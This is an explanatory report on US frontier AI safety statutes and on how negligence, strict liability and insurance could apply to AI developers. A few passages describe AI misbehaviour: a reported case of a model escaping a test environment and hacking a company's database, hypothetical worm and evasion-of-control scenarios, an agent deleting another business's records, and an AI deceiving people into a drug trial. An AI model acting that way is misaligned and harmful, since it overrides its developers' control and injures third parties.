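# Safety laws for frontier AI models: the standard of care and how it has been drafted

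## What frontier AI safety laws are and how they came about

Frontier AI safety laws are statutes that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators wrote them to lower the risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or very large losses, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and rewrote its act three months later. Illinois enacted a third in July 2026. The European Union regulates the same class of models through its AI Act of 2024. The US Congress has passed no equivalent.

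### Frontier models and training compute

The three state laws define a frontier model, in nearly the same words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini fit that description, but a system that recommends films based on viewing habits does not, however large it is.

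Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Each round of adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, which are called operations. The threshold of 10^26, a hundred trillion trillion, is a running total of these operations. It is easily mistaken for a speed because the abbreviation FLOPS can also mean operations per second. Both the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, define it as operations per second. A bill that copied that definition would set a threshold for hardware instead of for models. Under the New York and Illinois texts, a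 developer adds up the operations of the original training run and those of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification it makes.

Legislators chose compute because capability has so far tended to rise with it. The Assembly committee attributes most progress in AI to scaling, so the frontier models at any given time are generally those that took the most computing to train. A compute threshold also lets a developer know before it finishes training that the law will apply, since New York's definition covers anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to pass the threshold. The EU's default threshold for its strictest tier is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

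The duties fall on whoever trains the model. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a business that buys an ordinary AI application takes on none of the developer's obligations in New York. One reason for placing the duties on developers is that they know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they have tested them. Another is that developers decide whether to release a model and how to protect its weights from theft, and those decisions affect every later user. A safety duty on users would also do little to restrain the few who intend mass harm, whose conduct is already criminal. The competing approach regulates AI by the setting in which people use it, such as medicine or lending, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California relied on it when he vetoed the first of these bills.

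Under the enacted laws, most of the heavier duties apply only to a large frontier developer, meaning one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### Three kinds of duty

A safety law can require a developer to act with a certain level of care, to carry out listed procedures, or to disclose what it does. The choice determines what a court or regulator must decide when something goes wrong.

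A duty of care sets a level of caution and leaves the developer to work out what that requires. The usual standard is reasonable care, the caution that a reasonable person would take in the same position. A similar rule forbids creating an unreasonable risk, one that a reasonable person would not accept given its size and the burden of reducing it. Both rules can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the legislature voted, but a developer may not learn whether it did enough until a judge rules.

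Procedural duties require developers to take specific steps, such as testing the model, reviewing the safety plan every year and hiring an auditor. Breach is simple to establish because it depends only on whether a required step took place. But if the steps are poorly chosen, a developer can complete them all and still release a dangerous model.

A duty of disclosure requires a developer to publish its practices or report them to the state, but largely lets the developer decide what those practices are. The developer breaks such a rule by publishing nothing or publishing something false. According to the Assembly committee, the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 prescribed no particular standard for safety plans and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

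Actual statutes mix the three. The main document under the enacted laws is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that departs from its own framework. Publication turns a company's plan into an enforceable promise, though the company chooses how much to promise. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, said in an interview for Dougherty's (2026) *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that a developer could do everything its framework lists and have an auditor confirm it, and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world".

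### From care to disclosure

Since 2024 the main duty in these bills has moved from care to disclosure, as the table shows.

| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Care, with procedures: take reasonable care against critical harm; test, keep a shutdown capability, hire an auditor |
| Report of California's frontier AI working group | June 2025 | Advisory | None; recommended transparency and incident reporting |
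| First RAISE Act (New York) | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Replaced March 2026 | Care, with disclosure: do not deploy a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure |
| Final RAISE Act (New York) | Signed March 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Disclosure |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Disclosure, with a yearly independent audit |
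| Federal bills | 2026 | None enacted | Differs from bill to bill |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the organizations that promote it, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. It also lists several technology companies and labor organizations as supporters. The bill would have required a safety protocol before training began, created a state Board of Frontier Models and made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a covered model. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill was not a licensing regime, because it would prohibit a model's use only in extreme cases of unreasonable risk.

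Opposition to the bill was broad. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amendment could fix the bill and that a national approach would avoid fragmented rules. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress lists NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom among those who asked for a veto. Publicnow recounts that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill "well-meaning" but expected its penalties and limits on open-source development to harm innovation, and that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, also wrote against it. The Assembly still passed it 41 to 9, Ghaffary (2024) reported. Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it selected models by size and cost.

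Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, influenced later legislation. It argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The report argued that AI developers likewise know the most about their models' risks, and that sharing this information with policymakers and outside experts would allow better-informed oversight without stifling innovation. It advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. It warned against relying on any single threshold and recommended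 that governments be able to change both what a threshold measures and its numerical value. It also proposed that independent experts evaluate models.

Wiener based SB 53 on this report. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action were among the bill's supporters. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July 2025 draft, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair, took the softer position of "opposed unless amended". The Assembly committee tried to add yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before final passage. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

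New York's original bill was closer to SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, and the legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, five days before the California report appeared. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the whole article with one modeled on SB 53, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California", as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan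 write in *The new frontier*. The amended act mentions care only in its legislative findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

Illinois started from that shared template. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, and many Republicans co-sponsored it. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction by adopting aligned rules. The Daily Herald reported that legislators amended the bill to address concerns about the audit from Anthropic, Secure AI and Senate Republicans. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected that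 private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act even though the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers and has asked Congress for a light national law that would displace state rules.

CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed and that those mirroring industry practice became law. The record supports this, but the finding is only about which bills can pass. Leading developers had already pledged in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 to adopt safety frameworks, and Anthropic had published its own proposed transparency law to inform the debate in the states. Company support for SB 315 is therefore fair evidence that companies of that size can bear its duties, but weak evidence that those duties reduce risk. The three enacted laws are also not three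 separate judgments in favor of disclosure, since New York and Illinois largely copied California.

### What is in force, and what starts when

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report, within 15 days, any critical safety incident listed in the statute.

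The final RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that New York opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that large developers must register by the day the act takes effect. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the system.

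Sources disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. The text the legislature passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets a start date of January 1, 2028 for only two duties. Section 10(a) requires a large developer to have a published framework from that date. Section 10(d) requires a yearly audit from the same date, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Section 18 forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state from January 1, 2027 without a disclosure statement on file that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Dougherty gives January 1, 2028 for the whole law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give January 1, 2027, with some obligations starting a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier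 AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2027 for the act, but one passage lists transparency and incident reports among the duties beginning in 2028.

The act sets no specific start date for the remaining duties: transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the protections for employees who report dangers. It also has no general clause on when it takes effect. The bill summary on LegiScan gives January 1, 2027, so these duties probably begin then.

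On that reading, a large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments made under its safety framework from January 2027, but Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have one and New York will from January 2027. Without such laws in other states, a state that copied the Illinois dates would have a year in which developers had to publish these reports but were not required to have a framework.

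## What ordinary negligence law already asks of a developer

A developer whose model injures someone can already be sued without any new statute. The claim would usually be for negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Judges have developed it case by case, and each state has its own version. Legislatures can change it or stop it from applying, but according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, no law gives software a general exemption.

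Plaintiffs have already begun suing AI companies for negligence, including over suicides that families blame on chatbots. In one case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will produce no verdict on how careful they should have been.

A plaintiff suing a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. The plaintiff only has to show that each point is more likely than not.

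### Duty and damage

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That includes people who have never used its products. For example, a developer would owe it to the victims of a pathogen that a stranger made with the help of its model.

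The duty also covers conduct before any sale. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence can apply to careless use of a model inside the company, weak protection of its weights and open release. Product liability, which is stricter in some respects, would not cover many of these cases, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

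In negligence cases, courts compensate physical injury and property damage, but compensate financial loss or distress on its own only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan finds that a customer defrauded by a badly built AI sales agent has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine. Election interference also fits that doctrine poorly. Courts already compensate the deaths, serious injuries and property damage covered by the state frontier laws, so a new statute overlaps with existing law on those harms.

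### Breach, expertise and custom

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. Sincere belief that a model was safe is no defense if a reasonable developer would have known better.

The care the law expects of a developer depends partly on its expertise. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, jurors may consider a defendant's superior skill and knowledge when deciding what care was reasonable. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and expected it to keep up with research on its product. A frontier developer would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that an ordinary software company would not have known how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

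Courts also look at what other firms do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organization RAND, found that if most of an industry takes a precaution, courts will typically treat a firm's failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. They advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities, watch for misuse by customers who use a model through the company's servers, secure the weights, and release models in ways that make safeguards hard to remove. A developer that skips a common practice should replace it with something comparably rigorous. Safety-minded companies can raise the legal standard for their rivals by publicizing what they do. The safety frameworks that California now requires should help plaintiffs show what the industry does, since they put each large developer's practices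 on record.

A company that follows industry custom can still be negligent. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing barges of coal along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

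An AI developer could therefore follow common practice and still lose a negligence case. The rule would be weaker if courts treated developers like doctors, as some legal scholars have proposed. In medical malpractice cases, courts have traditionally let the profession's own customs largely set the standard. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, that approach would give them a good deal of control over their own standard.

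### The Hand test

Hand later offered a way to decide which precautions reasonable care requires. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The defendant should have taken the precaution if

B < P × L

Few safeguards remove a risk entirely, so P is best read as the reduction in probability that the safeguard brings. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 0.5%. The reduction is 2.5 percentage points, and 2.5% of $1 billion is $25 million. The developer owes the precaution. Now divide both probabilities by ten:

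| Invented case | Chance without safeguard | Chance with safeguard | Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss saved | Cost | Must the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3% | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Probabilities ten times lower | 0.3% | 0.05% | $1 billion | $2.5 million | $20 million | No |
| Lower probabilities, larger loss | 0.3% | 0.05% | $10 billion | $25 million | $20 million | Yes |

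The safeguard and its price are the same in every row. A tenfold error in either the probability or the loss is enough to reverse the answer, and two competent experts could easily disagree by that much because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate either one. The Hand test is still useful because it focuses their disagreement on the right quantities, but they have to estimate the values themselves.

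The problem is worse because a developer estimates the risk before release, while jurors judge that estimate after a disaster, when the disaster is likely to look more probable than it did beforehand. A drafter who relies on reasonable care therefore has good reason to make developers record their estimates and reasoning before release. Jurors seldom see the formula; judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. A statute can add factors for jurors to weigh, as SB 1047 tried to do.

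The burden side of the formula can include benefits that other people lose because of a precaution. Ramakrishnan counts this in favor of negligence. If holding back a model would deprive hospitals or network defenders of a valuable tool, a court can weigh that loss. A developer that must pay for all harm regardless of fault, by contrast, may hold the model back even when release would do more good than harm.

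### Causation and deliberate misuse

The plaintiff must next show that the injury would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This can be hard when a model only improves someone's odds of causing harm. Suppose a model raises a terrorist's chance of making a working pathogen from 10% to 15%, and the attack succeeds. Ten out of every fifteen such successes would have happened anyway, so on these figures alone the plaintiff loses, even though the developer has raised the risk by half. Records of how the attacker used the model might supply the missing proof. In other cases the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of stolen bank login details.

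The injury must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. When a third party causes the harm on purpose, defendants have traditionally argued that the criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation. According to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, most American courts now reject that argument if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. They also say that some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others reject such claims on policy grounds. States have split in this way over the liability of gun makers. The authors expect similar splits over AI, so a developer could face different rules in different states after a single attack.

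Foreseeability should be getting easier to prove, because developers now report the dangers themselves. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Ramakrishnan recounts that in June 2026 it reported that one model had reached that point. A company that has published such a finding will struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

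A related difficulty arises when a model acts on its own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a model's autonomy can hide the link between human choices and the harm, and they propose treating a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care behind it. The difficulty is real but easy to overstate, since a plaintiff generally has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have predicted each step. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues considered a hypothetical developer whose model writes a computer worm during testing, which then escapes and causes damage worldwide. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. In July 2026 an OpenAI model did escape a contained test environment and hacked another company's database, so developers can no longer say that nobody had thought of such an escape.

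Proving breach remains expensive because the company holds the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and governance makes liability hard to establish, and they propose fuller safety documentation. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer carelessness from the model's behavior when it has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

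### How jurors assign fault

There is little evidence on how jurors would handle such cases. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) recruited 199 US adults online as mock jurors. The researchers first taught them three conditions for fault: a lack of reasonable care, harm that would not have occurred otherwise, and a foreseeable result. Each participant then judged two of four invented accidents, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, an AI system asked to repair a restaurant's website deleted another business's records from a shared server.

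Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that built and deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned the system 65% of the fault for deleting the records and saw no reason to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion."

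The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%), participants moved at least part of that blame to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grows in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for rescaling, the victim or user still gained blame in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

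In the last round, participants learned how their fault percentages would determine damages. Some were given rules with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Few changed their findings to get around the rule. In this group, 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group.

The study gives some support to the idea that lay people can apply a standard of care. When participants thought one party had a greater obligation and ability to prevent the harm than another, they assigned it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced about 58%. The study also suggests that a developer may escape some of the blame because jurors place it on the machine. To protect victims, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability among careless deployers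 and users, which would let a victim collect the whole award from any one of them.

But every participant used the same care test, so a drafter cannot tell from the results whether jurors would treat "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" differently. The participants all had college degrees, heard no expert witnesses and never deliberated together. None of the accidents involved mass casualties or a company accused of ignoring its own safety tests.

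### Why catastrophic losses are different

A lawsuit deters a company only up to what the company can pay. If a firm worth $50 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, bankruptcy caps its loss at a twentieth of the harm, so the firm has too little financial reason to prevent it. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they consider an enormous award unfair, and after the worst disasters there might be no working court to hear the case.

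The other elements of negligence also become less reliable at this scale. Custom is a weak guide when the industry is young and its practices keep changing. Causation is harder to prove when users, firms that modified the model and criminals all contributed to the harm. Courts rule only after the harm, often years later, and because most claims settle, there are few rulings for other developers to learn from. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey add that a developer with eccentric views about risk may not believe it will be sued.

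Ramakrishnan's later article points out that when a developer investigates a danger, it creates evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from looking for dangers and publishing what they find, even though society depends on them to discover the risks. This is a strong argument for the disclosure duties in the state laws, which negligence law cannot easily replace, and for giving outsiders the power to check how developers investigate risks.

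These writers conclude that liability should supplement rules set in advance. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Ramakrishnan is an author of all three works. He is also one of two scholars leading the American Law Institute's project on AI, according to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so his views may well reach the courts.

### The case for liability first

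The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with the others and argues that liability should take priority over regulation. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability makes them pay. Regulators know less about frontier models than the developers do, so they will set some rules too strictly and others too loosely. They can require established safety practices but are poorly placed to make companies search for new ones. Even van der Merwe and colleagues, who would choose regulation if they had to pick one, accept that courts can adapt to each case and that many courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency.

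Weil thinks ordinary negligence law is inadequate, though. He writes in Noema that developers are liable only for omitting well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. This is a little too pessimistic, since under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can require a precaution that few firms use. But a court is unlikely to find a developer careless for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented, and Weil notes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that current law does not count a decision not to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

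He therefore proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took all reasonable care. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they rarely add to the list. Some legislators have proposed a version of it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make developers liable for injuries to non-users when the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. The European Union has gone further for defective products with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats AI systems as products and covers those released from December 9, 2026.

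Weil would use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, to make a company pay for risking a catastrophe while it still has the money, because the losses from the catastrophe itself would be too large to collect. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial that injures 100 of them, and each is owed $100,000 in compensation, for a total of $10 million. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million.

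Current law is an obstacle to these punitive damages, which generally require malice or recklessness and would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times compensation would be constitutional. The award also depends on a probability that is as hard to estimate as those in the Hand test. If the true probability were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same guess earlier and with less information, because jurors will have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply about regulators who set detailed technical rules, but it is weaker against a duty to disclose, which does not depend on an official estimate of the risk.

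Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if catastrophes happen without smaller accidents first. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large risk. Although he prefers liability to regulation, he wants legislatures to announce the new rules in advance, since judges would take too long. He therefore disagrees with supporters of regulation mostly about what a statute should contain. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas rejects both liability and regulation at the state level. As Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability*, Frazier thinks AI norms are too new for courts to apply existing tort law and favors a federal moratorium on state rules.

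### Insurance as a regulator

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to provide coverage, or investors to put up enough capital instead. This would bring in a more cautious decision-maker before any harm occurred. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares such insurance to car insurance, where safer drivers pay less.

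Insurance can make people careless because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can price each client's risk separately, leave the client to pay part of any loss, inspect the client's practices or refuse coverage. Insurers have sometimes done this well, but at other times they have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking and led clients to hide information.

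Trout finds that frontier AI has many of the conditions in which insurers could help, including firms that could not pay for a catastrophe, a race for market share and overconfident founders. Trout argues that a broad requirement to buy ordinary cover would waste this opportunity, and favors a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, with one specialized insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally the developers would own the insurer jointly, so that each had a stake in the others' safety. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

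Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The proposal addresses one weakness of negligence law, because a developer would pay for risk before anyone was hurt. An insurer would still have to account for uncertain probabilities in the premium, and no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar loss. Trout does not expect such an insurer to emerge unless a legislature requires the cover.

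## Defining the harms and the developers a law covers

Negligence law applies to every developer and to any physical injury the developer could have foreseen. A frontier safety law is narrower, so it has to specify which developers it covers and which harms they must guard against. If those definitions are narrow, even a bill with strict duties can bind almost no one.

### Which harms count

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" for an event. The enacted laws use "catastrophic risk" for a "foreseeable and material" possibility of such an event. This suits a disclosure law, since a developer has to describe the danger before anything has happened.

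The table compares the enacted laws with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the New York State Senate's published text of the first RAISE Act. SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 and the final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) share one definition.

| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
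| Money | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions | No separate route | On any target, if no human meaningfully oversees the model |
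| Other crimes by the model | Any in the Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, under New York's penal law | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Further routes | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | Model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Causal words | "Caused or materially enabled" | The same, with extra conditions if a human intervenes | "Materially contribute" |
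| Publicly available information | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded, on narrower terms |

SB 1047 left the courts to define "mass casualties", so nobody could have known in advance whether 20 deaths were enough. The later texts set a number, and the enacted laws also require the deaths or losses to arise from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent steals $20 million from each of 100 banks over a year. The losses total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 100 incidents, each far below the threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act had no single-incident requirement, and SB 1047 expressly included a series of cyberattacks.

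A law's coverage depends at least as much on the routes to harm it lists as on its numerical thresholds. Criminals might direct a model step by step while they shut down a power grid, causing $3 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have covered this if the model gave them precise instructions. The enacted laws probably would not, because humans oversaw the attack throughout. If the criminals had set the goal and left an agent to do the rest, coverage would depend on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, which none of the statutes defines. The short list of crimes also omits arson, so if an agent burned down a warehouse district, the laws would not cover the harm unless the agent had also evaded control or its conduct amounted to a cyberattack.

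The enacted laws count intangible property as property but do not count a fall in the value of shares. A model that caused a company's shares to lose $5 billion in value would not meet the financial test on that basis alone. The first RAISE Act referred to "damages to rights in money or property", which could be argued to cover such a loss.

### How closely the model must be connected to the harm

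None of the texts defines "materially enabled" or "materially contribute". In ordinary legal use, "materially" rules out trivial involvement. The enacted wording, "materially contribute", probably covers more cases than "materially enabled", because a contribution can be one cause among several, while enabling something means making it possible.

The first RAISE Act added three conditions for cases where a person used the model to do harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor", which in tort law means a cause that reasonable people would consider more than remote or trivial. The person's conduct had to be foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities. There also had to be a different design, security measure or safety protocol that could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

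A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. A trained microbiologist has failed for months at one step in producing a pathogen. A frontier model finds the mistake, and the pathogen kills 120 people. Without the model, the microbiologist would probably have solved the problem a year later.

Under the enacted laws, a large developer must assess the risk of this kind of event if the risk was foreseeable and material. The model gave expert-level help and contributed to the deaths. Under "materially enabled", the developer can plausibly argue that its model only sped up an attack that was coming anyway. It has a stronger argument under the first RAISE Act, which used the phrase "probable consequence". The developer could foresee that somebody might misuse the model in this way, but such an attack was hardly a probable result of releasing it. Courts sometimes read "probable consequence"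 to mean little more than foreseeable. Read literally, though, the phrase would exclude most misuse that is unlikely but disastrous, which was a large part of what the act was meant to prevent. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the final act dropped both "substantial factor" and "probable consequence".

If a journal article had already explained the missing step, SB 1047 might not have covered the case, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere. The enacted laws probably would cover it. They exclude information only if it was public "in a substantially similar form", and a general article is not much like a diagnosis of one person's failed experiment. The first RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information.

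The sources that count as public also differ. SB 1047 excluded information available from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives. Those sources included smaller chatbots, so the exclusion would have grown as small models improved. The enacted laws count only sources other than foundation models, which is the better wording to copy because it avoids that problem.

### Tests of size, cost and revenue

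All the US texts start from a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Because the test used market prices, a company with its own cheap chips could not avoid coverage by showing that it had spent less.

As computing gets cheaper, a cost test allows more of it. If 10^18 operations cost $1, then 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and the compute and cost tests set the same threshold. If the price falls to 40 cents, $100 million buys 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the effective threshold. Each time the price halves, that threshold doubles without a change in the law. SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar amounts with inflation, which would have pushed the threshold up a little faster.

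The enacted laws dropped the cost test and use revenue to identify large frontier developers. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the September hearing. Revenue unrelated to AI also counts. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing does not count as large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing start-up that passes the threshold does not count as large until the following January.

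The first RAISE Act instead defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. This definition would have covered the well-funded start-up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) nevertheless concluded that SB 53 might apply to more companies, because it imposes lighter duties on frontier developers of any revenue.

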